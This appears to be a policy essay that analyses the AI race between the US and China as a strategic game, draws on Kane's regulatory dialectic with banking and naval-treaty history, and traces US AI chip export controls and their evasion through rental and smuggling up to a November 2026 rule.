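The best-known argument that second place is intolerable comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which has reportedly influenced officials in Washington. He writes that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". If AI systems speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow very quickly.

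Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a small lead may not be decisive. In their example, AI advances through numbered levels of capability, and a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military power also depends on producing drones and other weapons in large numbers, which better software alone does not do. James Fearon, whose model of arms races allows a peaceful build-up, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, according to Rendall and colleagues. The main dispute is whether a small lead would grow or fade, and the evidence does not yet settle it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI could find ever more efficient ways to train its successors.

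Aschenbrenner also argues that the rival will not stop. He considers any arms control agreement "extremely unstable" when superintelligence is close, because one country could break it and win before the other responded. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, soon after a public call to prohibit the technology.

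One company's plan does not show what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered to hold back, and the public evidence that Beijing is racing to superintelligence is weak. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that anyone can be certain. A country that races because it assumes its rival will can cause the rival to race. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the claim that another company will build AGI if this one does not makes AGI seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse for inaction.

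Speed secures a lead only if rivals cannot copy the result. Tan argues that even a slim chance of controlling AGI is better than the follower's chance of zero, but rivals can steal a model or imitate it through distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand the best-equipped state attackers. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine* argues that the United States cannot secure a permanent lead over China by racing if China can copy each breakthrough. A rival that feared defeat might also attack data centres.

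The objection is strongest against the claim that racing leads to permanent dominance. A country whose model is stolen can run it on a larger scale than the thief if it has far more chips, so racing may still bring an advantage. Racing is less clearly useful if the rival speeds up in response, since two sides that accelerate equally have the same chances of winning as before.

The best defence of the last premise is that researchers have to study powerful systems to learn how to control them, and that those systems may eventually do much of the safety research themselves. Slowing AI would then slow safety research too. Faster progress would also bring medical and economic benefits sooner.

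Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that faster development leaves researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if nobody can stop development when the results are bad. The two authors list five routes to catastrophe, including misuse, a preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to AI. Better control of AI directly addresses only one of the five. Laws and treaties also take more time than a race allows.

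These are good reasons to think racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, but they do not by themselves make restraint the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the added danger by lowering each side's payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1. A side that holds back alone still gets 0, and a lone racer still gets 4, compared with 3 for mutual restraint, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Their case therefore depends on two other claims, that a country can influence its rival and that a catastrophe may be much worse than losing. Roussel and colleagues build the second claim into their model. Dung co-wrote both papers and the one by Rendall and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

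The premises also depend on each other, because if an AI catastrophe is much worse than defeat, a rival that sees the danger has a reason to stop too. An advocate of racing who accepts that the danger is very large must therefore explain why Beijing would ignore it.

### Telling the games apart

Each side would respond to its rival differently depending on the game, so its responses are the best evidence of which game it is in.

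| Game | Response to a rival that holds back | Response to a rival that races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | Hold back | Race |
| Chicken | Race | Hold back |

A pause by one developer is a useful test of which game the race is, but only if its rivals know about the pause and believe it will last. If they also slow down, the game is probably a stag hunt. If they speed up, it is a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, and only their response to a rival determined to race can distinguish the two. Companies may also slow down for their own reasons, such as an incident that frightened all of them.

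Evidence about the payoffs also helps identify the game. If followers keep catching up within months, the winner's advantage is too small to support the case for racing. Failures during testing help show how dangerous a lone racer would be. It would also help to know whether companies test less when a competitor's release is close, because the race is a game of chicken only if rivalry makes them careless. The game may differ between pairs of rivals. Two American companies under the same laws may be in a stag hunt while Washington sees its rivalry with Beijing as a prisoner's dilemma.

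Leaders' statements are weaker evidence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the leading companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries and an attempt at coordination with China. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Days earlier, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had included a quotation calling the idea of racing at all costs "absurd".

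Such calls for regulation do little to show which game the companies are playing. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would want a rule that binds everyone, and a company in a stag hunt would want assurance that its rivals will also hold back. A leading company that saw little danger might want rules that protected its lead. Bueno de Mesquita says that calls for regulation need not come from concern for the public, since common limits relieve firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Others are more sceptical. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, calls Amodei's proposal "dubious". The column in The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them.

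Statements in favour of racing are just as ambiguous. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". If he meant it, the American government sees the race as close to winner-takes-all, which leaves the least room for a mutual pause. But in a game of chicken, a side does better if it convinces its rival that it will never slow down, so a government that privately feared an accident might say the same thing.

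A statement is better evidence of a speaker's beliefs when the speaker loses something by making it. Amodei warned of catastrophe while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The warning might have put off investors, but it might also have attracted them by implying that the company's technology was extremely powerful. Sacrifices reveal more about a company's beliefs, for instance how much compute it moves to safety research and how long it delays a finished model.

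## How rules and evasion drive each other

Some company leaders want rules that would bind every AI developer, and governments have already written rules meant to hold a rival back. The effect of both kinds of rule depends on how the regulated parties respond. Edward Kane, an American economist, studied such responses in banking from the 1970s onwards. He called the sequence of rule, avoidance and new rule the regulatory dialectic, after the philosopher Hegel's idea that two opposing forces produce a settlement, which then meets opposition. *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (Kane 2011) describes regulation as the thesis, avoidance and lobbying as the antithesis, and re-regulation as the synthesis, which becomes the next thesis.

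### Why regulators fall behind

Kane, in *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil*, assumes that nobody can write an economic rule without loopholes and that people will not act against their own interests for long. Each year that a rule stays in force, the people it restrains find better ways around it, and news of their methods spreads. Officials ban one method after another, but they lag "both in time and in quality". Private firms put more people on the problem than the government does, and those people have more to gain.

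When a rule fails early, it tends to grow, because its supporters blame poor enforcement instead of the idea and add penalties and reporting duties. The rule may last until its costs are obvious to ordinary citizens, or longer if its remaining supporters hold influential positions. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, hypothesized that bank managers adapt faster than regulators, and that rapid change in technology and markets widens the gap. If he was right, rules on AI should become outdated faster than rules on banks did.

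Kane was arguing against proposals for the government to steer credit to favoured borrowers. The two cases he traces in the earlier paper, Prohibition and the ceilings on deposit interest, are both failed rules, so they show how a cycle of rules and evasion works but not how often rules fail this way.

### The ceilings on deposit interest

In 1933 the US Congress banned interest on checking accounts and told the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to cap interest rates on savings deposits. The limits were meant to stop banks from racing to outbid each other for deposits. Many people blamed the Depression partly on this race, because banks had made risky investments to cover the cost.

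For about thirty years the ceilings on deposit interest rates hardly mattered. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) reports that in 1955 the ceiling on savings deposits was 2.5 percent, while the government paid only 1.75 percent on its short-term debt. By 1966 the government was paying nearly 5 percent. The Federal Reserve had raised the ceilings in late 1965, and large banks used the higher limits to draw money away from the savings institutions that financed most home loans. Mortgage credit became scarce, and Congress extended the ceilings to those institutions.

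Banks competed instead by giving depositors toasters and umbrellas and selling them services below cost. Savings banks invented interest-paying accounts that let customers write something very like a cheque. Regulators restricted the gifts, barred households from lending in the market where banks borrow from each other, and raised the minimum purchase of short-term government debt. They also abandoned the interest rate ceilings on deposits of $100,000 or more, in stages from 1970 to 1973.

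Interest rate ceilings still applied to small savers, but money market funds soon let them earn market rates by pooling their savings. The funds held $3.7 billion at the end of 1975 and more than $200 billion by 1982. Congress began to phase out the savings ceilings in 1980 and sped up the process in 1982. It did not lift the last ban, on interest on business checking accounts, until 2011.

### Six ways round a rule

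The bankers used several methods, and each calls for a different answer.

| Way round | What the regulated party does | Example | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Changes a product just enough to fall on the better side of a threshold | A carmaker raises a fuel rating from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon | A different threshold, or a measure that is harder to adjust |
| Substitution | Competes in something the rule does not limit | Banks offer toasters instead of interest | A limit on the wider quantity |
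| Relocation | Does the same thing where the rule does not apply | Banks run credit card businesses from Delaware or South Dakota | Common rules across jurisdictions |
| Intermediary | Acts through someone the rule does not cover | A clearing house spreads one large deposit over many banks, so that government insurance covers all of it | A rule on whoever finally benefits |
| Violation | Breaks the rule, usually in secret | Bootleggers sell liquor during Prohibition | More inspection and heavier penalties |
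| Pressure | Persuades the rule-maker to weaken, delay or drop the rule | Bankers offer voluntary guidelines to head off a law | Political support for the rule |

A firm that redesigns still competes on the quantity a rule limits but stays just within the limit, while a firm that substitutes competes on a different quantity. Both are normally lawful. Using an intermediary can also be lawful, but it becomes part of a violation when a buyer does it to hide its identity.

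Relocation can make regulators compete with each other. Kane (1984), in *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition*, counted up to 120 combinations of charter and regulator open to an American deposit institution. A state that attracted a bank gained taxes and jobs, so states had a reason to offer looser rules.

An industry can resist regulation by offering a concession, such as voluntary guidelines. In September 1974 a council of leading bankers published guidelines on which loans banks should favour. When Congress considered writing them into law in 1975, the bankers and the Federal Reserve lobbied against the bill and defeated it. By February 1976 the Federal Reserve's chairman was calling the guidelines against speculative lending "dormant".

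When regulators act slowly, evasion can also spread until it is hard to reverse. Under the law of the early 1980s, a company that owned a bank came under Federal Reserve supervision only if the bank both took demand deposits and made commercial loans. Firms avoided supervision by buying banks and dropping one of the two activities. The Federal Reserve widened its definitions of both activities in December 1983, but the Supreme Court overturned the change in 1986. Congress closed the gap in 1987 but let the existing firms keep their banks. Kane (2013), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, compares this kind of outcome to a squatter's right, because authorities are reluctant to undo a practice that many people already use.

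### Why cases gather just below a threshold

A numerical threshold is easy to apply, but it also lets firms see exactly how far they must move to avoid the rule. Suppose a firm must pay a fixed cost of 8 if its output is 100 or more, and cutting output by d units from its preferred level costs it 0.02d². A firm that prefers to produce 110 loses 2 by dropping to just below 100, and saves 8. A firm that prefers 120 loses 8 and breaks even. Every firm that prefers between 100 and 120 therefore produces just below 100, while larger firms keep their preferred output and pay. A chart of firm sizes would show a spike below the threshold and a gap above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

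Many French labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, and firms cluster at 49. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that these laws are equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

Carmakers do the same with fuel ratings. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that they fine-tune ratings so that cars just qualify for better treatment, for example under the US Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient cars. R&D World gives the step from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon as an example of such a threshold. Over 12,000 miles, that step saves about 2.4 gallons of fuel, so the change to the car does little to serve the rule's purpose.

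A gradual charge weakens the incentive to stay at a threshold. If the charge in the example were 0.4 for each unit above 100 instead of a lump sum of 8, only firms that wanted to produce 100 to 110 units would stop at 100, and larger ones would cut their output by 10 units. A ban can't be made gradual in this way, because a sale is either allowed or forbidden. Export controls that depend on a chip's performance, and AI laws that apply from a set amount of computing power, therefore give companies a reason to redesign their products to stay under the limit.

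### What a loose first rule costs

Firms avoid a rule only if doing so saves them money. Kane's 1984 paper gives the example of a rule that separates two lines of business, such as banking and insurance. Running them separately costs 10. Running them together costs 8, but getting around the rule adds 3, for a total of 11, so firms comply. Better computers then cut the cost of joint running to 7 and the cost of avoidance to 2. The total is now 9, so firms get around the rule even though it has not changed. If the government spends 3 on enforcement, society loses 5 in both cases. The other 2 is at first the saving that firms give up by complying, and later what they spend on avoidance.

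As a second example, suppose a government bans exports of a product worth 100 to its foreign buyer. The maker spends 8 on a redesign that falls just under the threshold and is worth 85. The government then tightens the rule, and the maker spends another 8 on a version worth 60.

| | Value denied to the buyer | Spent on redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Loose rule, one redesign | 15 | 8 |
| Revised rule, second redesign | 40 | 16 |
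| Strict rule from the start | 40 | 8 |

By the end of the cycle, the buyer loses access to exactly what a strict first rule would have blocked, but redesigns have cost twice as much and the buyer has had the better product in the meantime.

Whether a redesign is profitable depends on how quickly the government revises its rules. If the original product would have been worth 25 a year to the buyer for four years, the first redesign is worth 21.25 a year. Even if the maker could charge that full value, it would need about four and a half months to recover the 8 spent on it. If the government were known to revise its rules within three months, the redesign would lose money, and the maker would do better to go straight to a product well under the line.

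Strict rules have a drawback that the table leaves out. A government seldom knows in advance which version of a product is dangerous, so a strict rule also stops harmless sales, and officials often learn from the first redesign where the limit should have been.

### Battleships and missile launchers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which led to a contest in cruisers. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the negotiations by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 large warships, built or under construction, totaling about 1.9 million tons. The final list differed by a few ships. The treaty capped battleship fleets at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan.

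The Washington treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The navies bunched at the limit by treating the maximum as the standard size, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers secretly exceeded it. The London treaty of 1930 then allowed 18 of these heavy cruisers to the United States, 15 to Britain and 12 to Japan. Together they came to about 435,000 tons, less than a quarter of the tonnage that Hughes had proposed to scrap. The comparison is rough because many of the scrapped ships were old, but cruisers clearly replaced only part of the battleship race.

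The three navies started no new battleships between 1922 and the end of 1936, apart from two that the treaty allowed Britain. Some of the ships they gave up might never have been finished anyway, since all three governments were short of money. The treaties halted the most expensive part of the competition for about fourteen years, though they did not prevent the Pacific war.

Half a century later, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers. The agreement left the United States with 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union with about 1,600, and set separate ceilings for submarines. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States fitted 550 land-based missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten each, for a total of about 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers. By 1979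 the Soviet Union had more than 750 missiles with several warheads, and its largest could carry ten.

The freeze did not cause this build-up, since the first American missiles with several independently aimed warheads had entered service in 1970, partly to overwhelm missile defences. The agreement let the United States keep adding warheads to its missiles. It did stop the growth in Soviet land-based launchers, which had risen from fewer than 300 in the mid-1960s to about 1,500 in 1972. By 1979 there were about 1,400, partly because the Soviets had swapped old ones for submarine missiles. A companion treaty limited missile defences, which removed one reason for building more warheads. A direct cap on warheads came only with a treaty signed in 1991, which allowed each side 6,000 under its own counting rules.

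The naval limits were more effective than the missile limits because cruisers, the substitute for battleships, could not do a battleship's work. The missile limits encouraged countries to put more warheads on each missile. A missile with ten warheads could do more than a missile with one, and it made striking first more tempting because it might destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

### Does evasion mean that a rule failed?

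Evasion shows that a rule has some force, because people have no reason to evade a rule that doesn't constrain them. In 1955, for example, banks had little reason to get around the ceiling on savings interest rates by giving away toasters, because the ceiling was above the market rate. To judge a rule, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, then subtract the burden the rule placed on its makers.

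The deposit ceilings do badly on this test. They were partly meant to channel cheap money into housing, but studies that Kane cites found almost no long-run effect on the number of homes, while the smallest savers earned interest below the rate of inflation. Banks mostly obeyed the ceilings to the letter, but the ceilings still failed, unlike the battleship limits, which worked for years even though navies built around them.

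Kane counts every dollar spent on avoidance as waste, because banks and their regulators belong to the same society. Between rivals, a rule may be meant to impose costs on the other side. Suppose that A and B are equal rivals in Tullock's contest for a prize worth 100, and that a restriction leaves B, even after finding a way around it, with 80 cents' worth of effect for each dollar it spends. A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 56 percent and its expected gain from 25 to about 31, while B's expected gain falls from 25 to about 20. However, when the restricted product is made by a company in the country that wrote the rule, that country pays for the redesigns.

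Delaying a rival can also be a success, but only if the rule-maker uses the time, for example to prepare a defence or negotiate. When a race has no end point, a two-year delay is worth little if the rival then catches up and nothing else has changed.

The argument against tightening is that each round pushes the rival closer to replacing the supplier. Suppose the rival pays 20 for a product worth 100 to it, and could develop its own, worth 90, for 60. With free trade it gains 80 by buying and 30 by developing, so it buys. It still buys after the second redesign, when it gains 40. If a third rule cuts the product's value to 45, buying brings only 25, so the rival develops its own, which is better than either redesign. The government has then lost its means of control. The rule still hurt the rival, which paid 60 and lost time, but further tightening would not deny it anything.

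Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War had a similar effect on Chile. It cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives and fertiliser. German industry rapidly expanded a new process for making nitrates from nitrogen in the air, and Chile never recovered its former market. Money market funds also remained in use after the end of the interest-rate ceilings that had brought them customers.

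The argument is weaker where the rival would have built its own version anyway. The restriction then only brings the date forward, and the restricting government benefits while the rival relies on inferior supplies. China, for instance, already had reasons to want its own chips before the United States restricted sales. A rule can also hold a rival back for five years and strengthen it after ten. A government that expects the decisive period to come soon will give more weight to the initial delay.

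### When cycles settle

Kane holds that the dialectic has "no stationary equilibrium". Saunders and Patel, two Bank of England officials writing in 2021, think that it could settle in principle, but that outside events keep disturbing it. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, tighter limits on banks' borrowing pushed some risky activity into less regulated firms. Governments were also issuing debt faster than banks could grow to handle it, which gave those firms more room to expand. Kroszner and Strahan (2013) attribute the removal of the 1930s banking rules mainly to technological, legal and economic shocks. The history of the deposit ceilings supports their view, since there was little avoidance for thirty years until market rates rose.

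A cycle of rules and evasion ends when the next workaround would cost more than it would bring in. In the export example, the maker stops once a redesign would be worth less than 8 to the buyer. The cycle may also end because the regulated parties come to accept the rule, as Kane says well-brought-up children accept their parents' rules. Or the rule-maker may give up, as Congress did with Prohibition and the deposit ceilings.

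Cycles of regulation and evasion continue when technology keeps making rules easier to avoid, when the reward for avoiding them keeps growing, or when a rule limits something that has a good substitute. They also continue when some groups come to depend on the rule. Kane noticed that ceilings on deposit interest rates had created new institutions that could not survive without them and would lobby to keep them.

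Rules are also harder to enforce when the people or states they bind don't consent to them. Prohibition collapsed partly because millions of ordinary people stopped believing in it. A government that restricts exports to a rival imposes a rule that the rival never agreed to and has strong reasons to resist, so the cycle of rules and evasion is likely to continue until the rival no longer needs those exports. The parties to an arms treaty write the limits themselves, and each has some interest in keeping them, but the naval limits lasted only until Japan decided that it could do better without them.

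## US chip export controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the US Commerce Department, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded to the first two versions of the rules by designing chips that fell just within their limits. Chinese companies also rented and smuggled the chips they could not buy.

### Limits and redesigned chips

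The first rule covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it reached both of two thresholds, and the bureau would by default refuse applications.

One limit, set at 4,800, applied to computing speed, now called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The other limit, 600 gigabytes a second, applied to the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. That speed matters in training, when thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly share results.

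A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits on both computing speed and transfer speed, so Nvidia only had to reduce one. About a month after the rule appeared, it cut the transfer speed of the A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it as the A800. In 2023 it cut the H100 from 900 to 400 and called it the H800. Both kept the full computing speed of the originals. DeepSeek made up for some of the lost transfer speed with software that reduced the time its chips spent waiting for each other.

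In October 2023 the bureau dropped the transfer limit. A chip now needed a licence if it had a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a high enough density, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2025). Density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test stops a manufacturer from selling several small, powerful chips in place of one large one. The bureau also set lower limits for a second tier of chips, which needed a licence or advance notice to the government.

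Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below the second tier. It has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it reads its memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second against about 3,350. Memory speed matters most when a company runs a finished model, because the chip must reread the model's parameters for each word it produces. Nvidia had cut TPP, which the rule limited, and raised memory speed, which it did not limit, so the H20 was weak for training but good for serving users.

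| Chip | Rule | Limit | The chip's figure | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 | 600 GB/s between chips | 400 GB/s | The A100's computing speed |
| H800 | October 2022 | 600 GB/s between chips | 400 GB/s | The H100's computing speed |
| H20 | October 2023 | TPP of 2,400; density of 3.2 | TPP of 2,368; density of 2.9 | Faster memory than the H100 |
| H200 | January 2026 | TPP of 21,000; memory speed of 6,500 GB/s | TPP of 15,832; 4,800 GB/s | Everything (Nvidia did not redesign it) |

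Each redesigned chip stayed legal long enough for its maker to profit from it. Nvidia could sell the A800 for almost a year before the bureau revised the rule, and the H20 for more than a year. In December 2024 the bureau also restricted exports of the high-speed memory that AI chips use.

### The H20 reversal and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were urging companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the following quarter.

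In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip. The rule that followed (Federal Register, 2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This time officials set the TPP limit to fit the products. The H200 falls well below it, and the MI325X from Nvidia's competitor AMD falls just under it, at 20,919.

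The conditions also limited shipments to China to half of what the maker had shipped to American customers. The exporter had to certify that its sales to China would not delay any American order, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), exporters also had to identify their customers' remote users in certain countries.

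Chinese firms ordered more than 2 million Nvidia H200 chips, but the US State Department held up shipments for a security review, according to *The H200 Paradox* (2026), a secondary account by Introl, which sells data centre services. Introl also reports that a congressional committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for two years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes "mixed signals" about Washington's goals, since Washington was reopening chip sales while Congress considered closing off rentals.

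### Renting what they could not buy

A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent time on one in Malaysia. The October 2023 rule forbade exports to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not mention rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of American AI chips (National Law Review, 2026).

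Historian Chris Miller lists some of the customers in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*. Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan, and ByteDance rented from several in Southeast Asia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted tighter rules. Some analysts thought rental might give Washington leverage, because the US could cut off access once China depended on it.

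A related opening concerned Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden's administration published the AI Diffusion Rule to govern sales of AI chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Some companies took this to mean that a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary could buy Blackwell chips. A year later the bureau stated in guidance that the 2023 licence requirement had applied all along, as Quartz (2026) reported. Nobody outside the companies knows how many chips they exported in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off those chips or stop servicing them, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

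In August 2026, the US government was reviewing how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the review to the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

### The November 2026 rule

The bureau responded with a rule published on 16 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it took effect three days later, before the public could comment. The bureau's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads that wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

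Under the rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. Access to 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, exceeds the limit, as does access to 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which fit in 28 eight-chip servers.

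The limit is far below what the older rule permitted. The bureau reads the 2023 rule as already requiring a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia told operators in early November to keep at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese customers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Under that test alone, a Chinese company could rent 49,000 chips in a centre of 100,000.

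The drafters anticipated several ways round the new limit:

- **Linked data centres.** Sites that share work as a single system count as one, even if only a digital connection joins them.
- **Intermediaries.** Renting through a non-Chinese company does not help if that company trains models for a Chinese one or supplies models to it.
- **Later changes of use.** An operator that bought its chips lawfully needs a licence if it later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese firms.
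- **Ownership.** Sellers must obtain the data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the centre refuses, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use.

Data centres that already exceeded the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The only exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese online shop can therefore rent any number of chips to recommend products to its customers, as long as the system generates no text, images or software and the supplier reports the arrangement to the bureau.

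The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Recipients with an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The bureau may add more countries to this list. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A separate change makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

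The new rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers and placed the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new limit is less than half that, but it applies to computing power rented to covered companies, whereas the old one applied to chips shipped to any customer.

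### Weak points in the new rule

The most obvious way around the limit is to split chips across unconnected sites. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers. A company that rented 757 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites would have 7,570 chips while staying below the limit at each site. It could serve users from all ten sites but could not combine the chips for one training run, because connecting the sites would count as linking them.

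Even a single site under the limit is useful. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model on which R1 is based, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which took just under two months. A site with 757 H100s could supply the same chip-hours in about five months. The most capable models of 2026 need far more compute than V3 did, so the limit restricts frontier work much more than it restricts imitation of older models.

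The export controls do not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. A Chinese company could rent computing power from one, at least until Washington restricts that too. American officials could monitor such a customer and cut it off more easily than one renting abroad.

The exemption for recommender systems depends on operators knowing what their customers run. The same chip can rank videos or train a chatbot, and an operator that sees only encrypted traffic and power use may not notice the difference.

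The bureau's legal authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed one, and Congress has not passed it. American courts have struck down agencies' attempts to extend their own powers before, as the Supreme Court did in 1986 when the Federal Reserve tried to widen its definition of a bank. The rule also requires centres that provide "significant" computing power to obtain a licence, but doesn't define "significant" precisely.

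For now, suppliers are restricting sales more than the rule requires because they fear penalties. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports that some distributors refuse to sell to any company that rents even a little computing power to Chinese firms. Ten days after the announcement, Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Suppliers may ease these restrictions once they learn how the bureau treats borderline cases.

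### Smuggling and shell buyers

Courts have established only a small part of the smuggling that analysts believe takes place. In the largest case to end in a guilty plea by the end of 2025, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company admitted to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each.

In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people in Florida with sending Nvidia chips to China through a front company registered as an estate agency. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, and two others with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. The indictment describes dummy servers set up to deceive inspectors.

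Journalists and officials have made other accusations. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms, arranged $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of those chips may have gone to China. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in late November. A listing needs less proof than a conviction, and renting to Chinese companies was widely thought to be legal at the time. Tom's Hardware also mentions B300 chips found in a data centre that China Telecom uses.

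It can be hard to know who a buyer is. An investigation by CBS News and the research group C4ADS found that two of Nvidia's American partners belonged to Chinese companies. One of them, RiCloud AI, agreed to lease 300 B300 servers to what CBS described as a small whisky importer in Taiwan. Those servers would hold 2,400 chips with a combined TPP of about 130 million, almost eleven times the new limit for a data centre. The other, Aivres, is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker already on the US blacklist. Aivres servers worth about $3 billion went to data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The New York Times. An unlikely customer and a Chinese parent are grounds for suspicion, but neither proves that chips reached China.

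Chinese designers can also use a shell company to get their own chip designs manufactured. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying the Chinese firm Sophgo after a chip matching one Sophgo had ordered was found in a Huawei processor. Sophgo denied any link with Huawei. The bureau responded with the *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires factories to presume that an advanced chip is meant for a data centre unless they can show otherwise.

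Estimates of the total are far larger than the proven cases. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that smuggled Nvidia chips provide 22 percent of China's AI computing power and capacity rented abroad another 24 percent. Miller puts the rented share at about a fifth, and thinks it could have reached a third in 2027 without the new rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips, nearly 200 times as many as in the Texas case.

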